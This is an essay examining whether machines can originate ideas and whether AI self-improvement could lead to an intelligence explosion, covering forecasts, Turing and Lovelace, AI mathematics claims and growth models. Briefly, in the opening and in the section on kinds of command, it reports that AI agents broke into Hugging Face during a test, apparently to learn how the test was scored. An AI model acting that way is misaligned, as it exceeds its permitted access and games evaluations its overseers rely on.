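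His two reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, going well beyond their assigned task. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at agreement with other governments, including China's. He did not ask for a halt, but thought that even "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Frankenstein's worst decision is to abandon what he has made, so this argument is closer to Shelley's plot than to the moral usually drawn from it.

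Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly agreed with him. But Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes reactions that ranged from calling the essay a marketing ploy to calling it far too weak. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese response was hostile.

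A company that calls its product almost too powerful to build is also advertising it, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of the warning. But the advertising motive doesn't make the warning false, just as Kurzweil's hope of living forever doesn't make his forecast false. These developers reject the Babel version of the charge, which holds that the project will never be finished.

### Current forecasts

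The latest forecasts span about seventy years, partly because people disagree and partly because they are forecasting different things. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters define in several ways or not at all. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports on a survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares several groups' definitions and notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* doesn't give one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the most aggressive forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November.

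| Forecasters | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines can take over every occupation | Even odds by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
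| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| *State of AI Report* | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI is better than top experts at virtually every task | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |

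The first two rows come from the same survey. Doing every task and taking over every occupation sound almost identical, yet the forecasts for them are 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey are not sure why. The earlier date has moved quickly, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one. Only about one in ten invited researchers replied, and people at the leading companies were probably underrepresented.

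The institute's experts are more cautious than the median date of 2050 suggests, because that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, and they gave that only an 80 per cent chance. Someone who held both views would expect the chance that AGI has arrived to reach 50 per cent some time between 2050 and 2065.

In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent of them thought AGI already existed, just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 3.9 per cent thought nobody could ever build it. The sample is small, but it suggests that few researchers think AGI is beyond human reach.

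Most of the dates in the table are for machines that match or beat people at their jobs, which is roughly Chalmers's first premise, and none is for a singularity. The most important milestone for an intelligence explosion is an AI that makes human AI researchers unnecessary, because improvement could then continue without them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of something like this in 2027 not far below 50 per cent. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had come close by the end of 2028. He also reports that the researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and wants developers to pause.

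Lifland and colleagues changed their minds abruptly. In August, the most aggressive of them had given even odds of such a researcher arriving before 2029. They moved the date forward mainly because of a new outside estimate of how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had a chance of under 4 per cent in even their most aggressive model. They admit that the model was wrong and that they don't yet know why, so their new dates could be just as unreliable.

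## Whether a trained machine does only what it is told

Forecasts of AI systems that can replace human researchers depend on a machine's ability to find methods nobody has given it. Lovelace objected that a computer originates nothing, but she was writing about an engine that followed hand-written programs, so her objection may not apply to trained systems.

### Turing's replies to Lovelace

The physicist Douglas Hartree made Lovelace's remark famous again. From 1946 he campaigned against the phrase "electronic brain", writing to the *Times* that the new machines did exactly what their operators told them to do and nothing else. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) recounts that he strengthened his case in a 1949 book by quoting Lovelace, whom no computer pioneer of that century seems to have acknowledged before. Hartree still considered the matter unsettled, and added that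 whether people could build a machine that learned was an exciting question.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agreed with Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that the Analytical Engine could originate anything, but that this did not prove it couldn't. His first argument concerns what he called discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. For example, a wheel that turns a third of a circle every second, unless someone holds a lever, has three states, and a short table can list which state follows which. A computer that stores this table can imitate the wheel by looking up each next state. With enough storage, a universal computer can imitate any discrete-state machine in this way, and the Analytical Engine was universal. So if any digital machine can originate something, the engine could have done so too, given enough storage and speed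 and the right program.

Turing had shown that the limit Lovelace noticed does not come from the Analytical Engine's brass wheels and punched cards, but he had not shown that any digital machine originates anything. The limit applies either to every digital computer or only to the programs that people could imagine in 1843.

Turing then considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had guessed at a voltage instead of working it out. He thought that people who deny this wrongly assume, as philosophers and mathematicians often do, that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. The rules of chess, for instance, determine which positions are winning, but a person can know the rules without knowing which positions those are. Elsewhere in the paper he described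 a small program of his own that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the previous ones.

His discussion of learning machines comes at the end of the paper, and Abramson (2008), in *Turing’s Responses to Two Objections*, argues that it is the key to understanding his answer to Lovelace. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, he calculated, sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could play the imitation game well, and they could throw nothing away. He therefore suggested writing a simple "child" program and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. Whatever the machine did shortly before a reward would become more likely, and whatever it did before a punishment less likely. (He had tried this on one machine, with a teaching method that he admitted was too unorthodox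 for the experiment to count as a success.)

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". By contrast, a programmer who wants a calculation done tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought the teacher's ignorance made it strange to claim that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

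A learning machine can also look like a contradiction, because its rules are supposed to describe its behavior completely and yet change as it learns. Turing answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, which stays much the same while Congress passes and repeals laws under it. In a present-day system, the learning procedure would correspond to the constitution, and the numbers it adjusts would correspond to the laws.

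Turing did not claim that any of this proved his case. He also offered a comparison with a nuclear reactor, which he said was meant to produce belief rather than to convince. On Lovelace's account, a machine given an idea responds a little and then stops, like a piano string struck by a hammer. In a small reactor, the disturbance caused by an incoming neutron also dies away, but in a reactor above a certain size it grows. Turing thought that most human minds respond to an idea with less than one new idea on average, while a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. An intelligence explosion would be a similar chain reaction, in which designs lead to further designs.

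### Surprise is not the same as origination

Sylvie Delacroix, a professor of law and ethics, objects that Lovelace said the engine could not *originate* anything, while Turing answered a claim about whether it could *surprise* anyone. Her paper *Computing machinery, surprises and originality* points out that rainbows surprise people without originating anything. A mistaken guess about a voltage is also an ordinary kind of surprise.

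Delacroix's test case is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in one game astonished experts and made them rethink their understanding of Go. Delacroix calls the move "generative" but not original, because it was one of the many moves the rules allowed. AlphaGo needed only what she calls operational autonomy, which a pupil who has mastered long division also has. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), she says that originating something takes creative autonomy, the ability to challenge shared rules and expectations while still making sense to the people who hold them. This is harder than inventing something from nothing, and *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) notes that people, like computers, never start from scratch.

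Delacroix is right that surprise is a poor substitute for originality. Turing partly saw the problem, since he expected critics to say that the surprise came from his own mind and that the machine deserved no credit for it. But Delacroix's standard for originality is high. A mathematician who proves a difficult theorem by accepted logic also makes only moves that the rules allow. If generative moves can produce a better chip or a better learning procedure, then progress toward a singularity could go far without any machine being original in her sense.

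Other critics have tried to define origination by whether anyone can explain the output. Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed the Lovelace Test in 2001. A machine passes if it produces something by a repeatable process and its designer cannot explain how, even with all their knowledge and resources. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) reports the criticism that no machine could ever pass, because anyone able to build the machine could explain its output given enough time.

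Whether a trained machine can originate anything depends on what counts as an explanation of its output. Engineers can record every multiplication that led a language model to a particular word and still not know why it produced that word rather than another. If such a record counts as an explanation, no computer will ever originate anything, and neither would a person whose brain had been fully recorded. If an explanation must give a reason that people can follow, language models already produce many outputs that their designers cannot explain.

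### Wiener and Samuel

The question came up again in the journal *Science* in 1960, this time over an actual learning machine. Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, newspapers treated him as a better-educated Samuel Butler.

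Wiener's main example was a checkers program that IBM had developed. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the number of pieces gained and how freely they can move, each multiplied by a fixed weight. A learning program periodically reviews earlier games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and continues playing with those weights. Wiener wrote that after ten to twenty hours such programs could beat the person who had programmed them, though they remained clumsy at finishing off a game.

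Wiener accepted that people had chosen the list of factors, and that they might in principle eventually understand any machine they built. But he worried that a machine that works much faster than people can do harm before they understand what it is doing. For example, a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles. He therefore argued that people should make sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

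Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the company's checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that people are as mechanical as machines.

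The two men agreed about what the program did. If "put in" covers everything that follows from what the programmer wrote, Samuel was right. But in that case, he had put in a better player than himself without knowing how to play that well. His second alternative is also less absurd than he made it sound, since Turing was willing to think that the whole mind is mechanical.

Samuel (1981) still disagreed in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, where he described Wiener's fears as "largely unjustified". He also noted that Wiener had made the opposite mistake in 1952, by treating tasks that were merely difficult for computers as impossible.

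### A number nobody typed in

A very small trained system shows what Wiener and Samuel were arguing about. Suppose that a program multiplies its input by a single adjustable number, *w*. The programmer gives it one example: when the input is 2, the output should be 6. The program's output is 2*w*, so the squared error is (2*w* − 6)². The learning procedure calculates the slope of this error, which is 8*w* − 24, multiplies it by a step size of 0.05, and subtracts the result from *w*. If *w* starts at 0, this happens:

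- At *w* = 0 the slope is −24, so *w* rises by 1.2 to 1.2.
- At *w* = 1.2 the slope is −14.4, so *w* rises by 0.72 to 1.92.
- At *w* = 1.92 the slope is −8.64, so *w* rises by about 0.43 to 2.35.

Each step covers 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 3, and after ten steps *w* is about 2.98, even though nobody typed in a 3. If someone now enters 10, the program returns roughly 30, although neither number appeared in the example.

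Samuel could fairly reply that the 3 was there all along, since 6 divided by 2 is 3. This is less obvious with a second example. Suppose an input of 1 should give 4. The first example calls for a *w* of 3 and the second for a *w* of 4, so no value satisfies both. If the procedure minimizes the sum of the two squared errors, *w* settles at 3.2, which gets both examples slightly wrong.

The billions of adjustable numbers in a language model are the same kind of compromise, but between far more examples. The programmer's choices still determine the result, if we count the data and the random starting values among them. But nobody can predict the result without running the training.

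### Three kinds of command

"A trained system does what it is told" could mean that the system follows its machine instructions, its training objective or its user's requests, which are very different kinds of command.

A chip follows machine instructions exactly, apart from the occasional fault. It produces every word of a language model's output by carrying out additions and multiplications as instructed, even when the answer is wrong or the opposite of what the user wanted. Turing separated "errors of functioning", where the machinery breaks down, from "errors of conclusion", which a machine in perfect order can still make. Such a machine might type "0 = 1" all day. He made a similar point about people, who can disobey a red light even though their bodies always follow the laws of nature.

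The training objective is the measure of error that the learning procedure is designed to reduce, such as (2*w* − 6)². It is a command to the learning procedure, and the trained system never receives it. The developers get a system that did well on the training examples, but this may not determine what it will do elsewhere. In the example above, "multiply by 3" and "add 4" both turn 2 into 6, but they turn 10 into 30 and 14 respectively. The little program could only multiply. A large model can represent both rules and many others, so developers who want one of them may get another without noticing. Wiener's warning about purposes applies here, because a system can meet the objective perfectly in training and do something else afterwards.

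A user's request is just more input to a language model. The model usually complies because training made compliance more likely, and developers also train it to refuse some requests. They do not build models like the machine Turing imagined, which would automatically carry out a command like "Do your homework now" once it had accepted the command as well established. Obedience to the user is therefore a learned tendency, and it can fail. In July 2026, according to reports by OpenAI and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test without being told to, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

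Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" fits this incident fairly well, because people had set the agents a task and the break-in seems to have grown out of it. But if the phrase covers actions that the people in charge would have forbidden, it is no reassurance to them. The incident shows that a system can follow its machine instructions perfectly and still do something nobody asked for, though it doesn't show that the agents had needs or wishes of their own.

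### New results in mathematics

Lovelace allowed that the engine might produce new results, but thought that a person had to supply the method. Mathematics is a good place to test this, because computers can check proofs. But some claims have been embarrassing. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open Erdős problems, questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website of these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found published work that Bloom had missed, which was useful, but people had supplied the methods.

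Bloom later helped design a test that makes this mistake much harder to make. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), he picked 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026, based on their interest and difficulty. Each problem is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so a system cannot answer an easier question unnoticed. The system has one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture, with a budget of 300 dollars and 72 hours of working time per problem (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

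GPT-6 Astra, one of five systems in the first run, solved two problems, a score of 3 per cent. Every tested model has a published knowledge cutoff of June 2026 or earlier, before any of the solutions appeared (Epoch AI, 2026), so Astra is unlikely to have memorised them. People have since solved more of the problems, with or without AI, bringing the total to 17.

Two successes out of 68 count against the claim that a machine can never find a method without being given one, because people chose the conjectures and stated them precisely but did not say how to prove them. The same score is poor evidence that AI can replace mathematicians.

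An earlier AI solution provides stronger evidence about methods. Quanta Magazine reports that the solution used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that by July AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research. Its example is the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A sceptic can still say that the branch of mathematics already existed, but Lovelace also saw that a known idea would solve an unsolved problem when she noticed how to get the Bernoulli numbers out of a product of two series.

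OpenAI's own claims are much larger and harder to assess. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, mostly using one fixed procedure, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

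Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also some serious errors. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can judge how often the method works, or on what sort of problem.

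A Lean proof guarantees that the conclusion follows, but as SiliconANGLE (2026) explains, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for moving fluids always behave well, shows why this check matters. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and that OpenAI suggests its models may have found two separate proofs.

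The same article reports that in late October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical footing. OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it, so outsiders can't check the claim. Until they can read the proof, it is no evidence about what machines can originate.

### Whose ideas were they?

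A correct proof can still leave doubt about where the idea came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Biology has had a similar dispute. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said in a *New York Times* article that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

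If the complaints are justified, people supplied part of the thinking, and both results are weaker evidence of origination than they first appeared. Outsiders cannot easily check. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts behind its manuscripts, so readers cannot see what people told the model before it began. Epoch's test is smaller than OpenAI's collection but more informative on this question, because every system got the same problems on the same terms.

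People may also contribute by choosing the question. After Astra solved ten open problems in August, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only obstacle is that nobody has asked the right question and let the model work on it. But several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions in the October manuscripts, Infobae reports. Those questions were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this, so the suspicion is unconfirmed.

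### What the tool view can still say

The best argument for seeing computers as tools is that people set every goal and built every training run. Fung (2025) makes this argument about ChatGPT in a student essay, *Against Machine Originality*. ChatGPT's developers chose the data, the learning procedure and the feedback, and people decide what counts as a better response. Fung concludes that whatever looks original in its output is an extension of human design.

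Fung recognises that parents and teachers shape children too. Turing had asked how anyone could be certain that their original work did not grow from a seed a teacher had planted. Fung replies that children can revise their goals and take up new interests, whereas a language model cannot decide for itself what it should be trying to do. This difference between children and today's models is real, though perhaps not permanent, and it makes the argument depend on who chooses the goal. But a research assistant who works only on problems a professor assigns can still find a proof that the professor could not.

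This answer therefore removes most of the reason to see Lovelace's objection as an obstacle to a singularity. Its defender can accept that a machine may find an unknown method, surprise its makers or act against its user's wishes. Lovelace's sentence remains true if "whatever we know how to order" includes "find a proof of this conjecture" when nobody knows the proof. But the phrase can then also include "find a better way of training a model", and the only remaining question is how well a machine can carry out that order.

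The claim that people built every training run describes how companies have worked so far, and developers already give part of this work to AI systems. If a machine one day planned and ran the whole training of its successor on an engineer's instructions, Samuel could still trace the successor's behaviour back to that engineer, who might have no idea how the successor worked.

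## Whether each improvement would make the next one easier

Suppose an engineer orders a machine to design a better machine, and it succeeds. An intelligence explosion follows only if each successor also designs a better machine, without the gains shrinking to almost nothing. Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, is meant to guarantee this.

### How fast the gains can fade

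If each generation improves on the last by 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, a hundredfold gain takes 49 generations. But Chalmers admits that the gains might halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never passes 1.214, so the machines end up about 21 per cent better than the first designer, however many generations follow.

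A gentler decline than halving also stops the process early. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before (10 per cent, 9 per cent, 8.1 per cent and so on), the machines never reach three times their starting level. McDermott had series like these in mind in *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers* (2012).

Gains can also keep shrinking while their total grows without limit. Suppose the first generation gains 10 per cent, the second half as much, the third a third as much, the fourth a quarter as much, and so on. Capability eventually passes any level, but a hundredfold improvement takes about 60 billion billion generations. The proportionality thesis has to hold fairly well for dozens of generations, though not forever.

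### Growth as an equation

Counting generations leaves out how long each one takes, and a more capable designer might also finish sooner. A simple equation includes both effects:

rate of progress = *c* × *A*ᵖ

Here *A* is capability, *c* is a constant, and *p* determines how much existing capability helps to produce more. If *p* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the rate of progress, so *A* grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If *p* is below 1, the yearly percentage falls as *A* rises. If *p* is above 1, the percentage rises, and the formula gives an infinite *A* at a finite date (hyperbolic growth). The table shows three cases in which *A* starts out growing at 10 per cent a year.

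| *p* | *A* doubles after | Hundredfold after | Ten-thousandfold after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 180 years | 1,980 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 46 years | 92 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 9.9 years | just under 10 years |

The three curves are hard to tell apart until the first doubling, so a few years of measurements won't be enough to determine *p*. Hyperbolic growth also doesn't have to be quick. If *p* were 1.1, the same starting rate would give a hundredfold rise after 37 years and reach infinity only after 100 years.

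A 10 per cent gain in every generation corresponds to a *p* of 1 if each generation takes equally long. In the speed explosion, where each doubling takes half as long as the last, *p* is 2. It is also very nearly 2 in the best-known model of an intelligence explosion, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). As Thorstad explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), Bostrom calculates the rate of improvement by dividing "optimization power", the skilled effort put into improving a system, by "recalcitrance", the effort that a further unit of improvement takes. He assumes that optimization power rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*, while recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*.

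In Bostrom's example, a machine's intelligence, *I*, doubles in seven and a half months and reaches infinity at eighteen months. These figures fit a rate of progress equal to *k* × *I* × (1 + *I*). The 1 stands for the developers' constant effort and the second *I* for the machine's own contribution, which far exceeds the developers' once *I* is large. The constant *k* is set so that the developers alone would double *I* every eighteen months.

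### Returns to research

Nobody can observe *p* directly, but economists have a way of estimating it from the history of research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a standard model of innovation to AI. For them, *A* is algorithmic efficiency. If a new method trains a model to the same level with half the computing power, *A* has doubled. A simple version of the model is:

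yearly percentage growth of *A* = *c* × *R*ᵃ ÷ *A*ᵇ

*R* is research effort. The exponent *a* is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* is above zero if ideas get harder to find, so that the same effort brings a smaller percentage gain as *A* rises.

Growth can stay steady only if research effort rises fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. The ratio *a*/*b* is the returns to research, *r*. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency, *A*, by the growth rate of research effort, *R*, over a period of steady progress gives an estimate of *r*. If *r* is 2, each doubling of effort eventually doubles efficiency twice.

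If AI systems do the research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. If *R* therefore rises in proportion to *A*, growth depends on *A*ᵃ ÷ *A*ᵇ and speeds up when *a* is greater than *b*, that is, when *r* is greater than 1. (In the earlier equation, *p* is 1 + *a* − *b*.) If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even in a laboratory where machines do everything. Cunningham and colleagues make this point against Good, who had thought the explosion certain.

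Effort might rise less than proportionately. If doubling *A* brings only half a doubling of research effort, *r* has to be above 2. More generally, the strength of the loop can be defined as *r* multiplied by the response of effort to efficiency. At a strength of 0.5, a 1 per cent improvement leads, through better AI researchers, to a further 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2 per cent. AI then doubles the pace of progress that people sustain by adding more chips and staff. At a strength of 0.9, AI makes the pace ten times as fast, but progress still depends on growth in chips and staff and fades if that growth ends.

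Above a strength of 1, progress accelerates without any outside growth. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It is Turing's nuclear reactor with a number attached, and it marks the difference between a large speed-up and an explosion. (They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case where capability goes to infinity.)

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind. Ordinary exponential growth would often be too slow. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with doubling every two years, it takes 20 years. He considers the faster growth in Bostrom's model an extraordinary claim, and argues that its proponents need extraordinary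 evidence rather than a few suggestive considerations.

Thorstad's example of what can go wrong is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to population growth, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The population is actually a little over 8 billion, and the forecast Thorstad cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The curve fitted past growth well but could not show when growth would stop reinforcing itself. A hyperbolic curve fitted to AI progress would have the same weakness.

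Thorstad rightly places the burden of proof on anyone who expects growth to reach infinity in eighteen months. Sustained growth over many orders of magnitude is less clearly extraordinary. He reports that the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022.

Thorstad expects AI research to resemble fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each further catch takes longer. The number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In developed countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold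 between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that having machines work on such a problem would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in the researchers.

The eighteen-fold fall is less damning when expressed as returns to research. Chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years, or 21 or 22 times over the period. To sustain this pace, research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of capacity, so *r* was about 5. If chips had been able to do chip research, progress would have accelerated as long as each doubling of capacity raised research effort by at least about a seventh.

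So ideas can get harder to find while progress speeds up. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also distinguishes the work an improvement takes from the time it takes, and notes that progress can accelerate if more contributors work in parallel and share their results. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much extra research better machines can do, and Thorstad has an argument about this too.

Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has mostly brought linear improvements in what computers achieve. Neil Thompson and colleagues found this pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If intelligence had risen in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad asks in what sense that could be true.

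This is a better objection than the eighteen-fold fall. If research effort rose only with the logarithm of chip capacity, growth would eventually slow even with an *r* of 5. But whether an improvement looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, and a rating that rises in a straight line could equally count as exponential improvement. The scale stops mattering if one measures directly how much more research a better system gets done.

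### What he makes of Chalmers and Bostrom

In reply to the objection about diminishing returns, Chalmers argued that a 10 per cent increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that raised the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10 per cent. As evidence, he compared Turing with an average person.

Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment, and the most favourable one, when computing was new and nobody had yet made the easy improvements. He accepts that gains may be proportionate or better early on, but denies that they stay so through a long series of improvements. He adds that Chalmers shifts from intelligence to skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, and the computers Turing designed may not have been able to design anything. Chalmers's example fails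 for these reasons, though his fallback argument about faster machines might still hold.

Bostrom gave five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Once somebody has emulated a human brain, programmers could quickly simplify the emulation or emulate other people's brains. Developers could train a machine on far more text, such as the whole Library of Congress, or run it on more hardware. We might be only one insight away from superintelligence. Or machines might become good enough at general reasoning to apply it to their own design. Thorstad finds the improvements to emulations, data and hardware plausible, but sees no reason to expect them to continue for long. He thinks the other two reasons merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

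Thorstad also says that Bostrom misread the history of chips. Bostrom had suggested that capacity doubled every eighteen months while the effort behind it stayed roughly constant. That amounts to setting *b* to zero in the equation for research, which would mean that ideas never get harder to find. Thorstad is right that the eighteen-fold rise in effort refutes this. But correcting it only reduces Bostrom's *p* from 2 to about 1.8, so growth is still hyperbolic. Thorstad's case against an explosion therefore also depends on his claim that intelligence lags far behind chip capacity.

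### Chips, experiments and copies

Thorstad's remaining reasons concern bottlenecks and physical limits. A program can't run faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the program runs only ten times faster. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and he does not expect all of these to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The parts of the best transistors are already only about ten atoms across, and packing more transistors onto a chip risks overheating it.

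A software explosion could begin before reaching any of these limits, but the fixed number of chips would be a separate problem. AI systems doing research need computing power to run, and more to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its models. If a laboratory got a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of them might have to wait to test their ideas.

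How much this would weaken the loop depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments or learn more from small ones, and more efficient algorithms would reduce the computing power each test needs. But if the value of a new idea shows only in a very large training run, more thought doesn't help much. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who co-wrote the paper, had tried to estimate from past prices how far thinking can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing this by giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

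Some experiments also take time no matter how many chips a laboratory has. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next. Training a model also consists of steps that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs at the same time, but don't make each run finish sooner.

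Trammell argues that tools for dividing and combining work, such as simulators or software that coordinates teams of AI agents, limit how much research effort is useful at any moment. The usual models leave out this limit. They allow each extra researcher to contribute less than the last, but assume that enough researchers could make progress as fast as you like. If the tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, the usual result stands. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

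A high *r* in the past is therefore not enough to predict an explosion, because it comes from a time when, in Trammell's view, laboratories mostly lacked researchers rather than ways to use them. He still thinks automated research would probably lead to an explosion, and says hardly anyone has studied how quickly the ceiling could rise. He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find out when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work.

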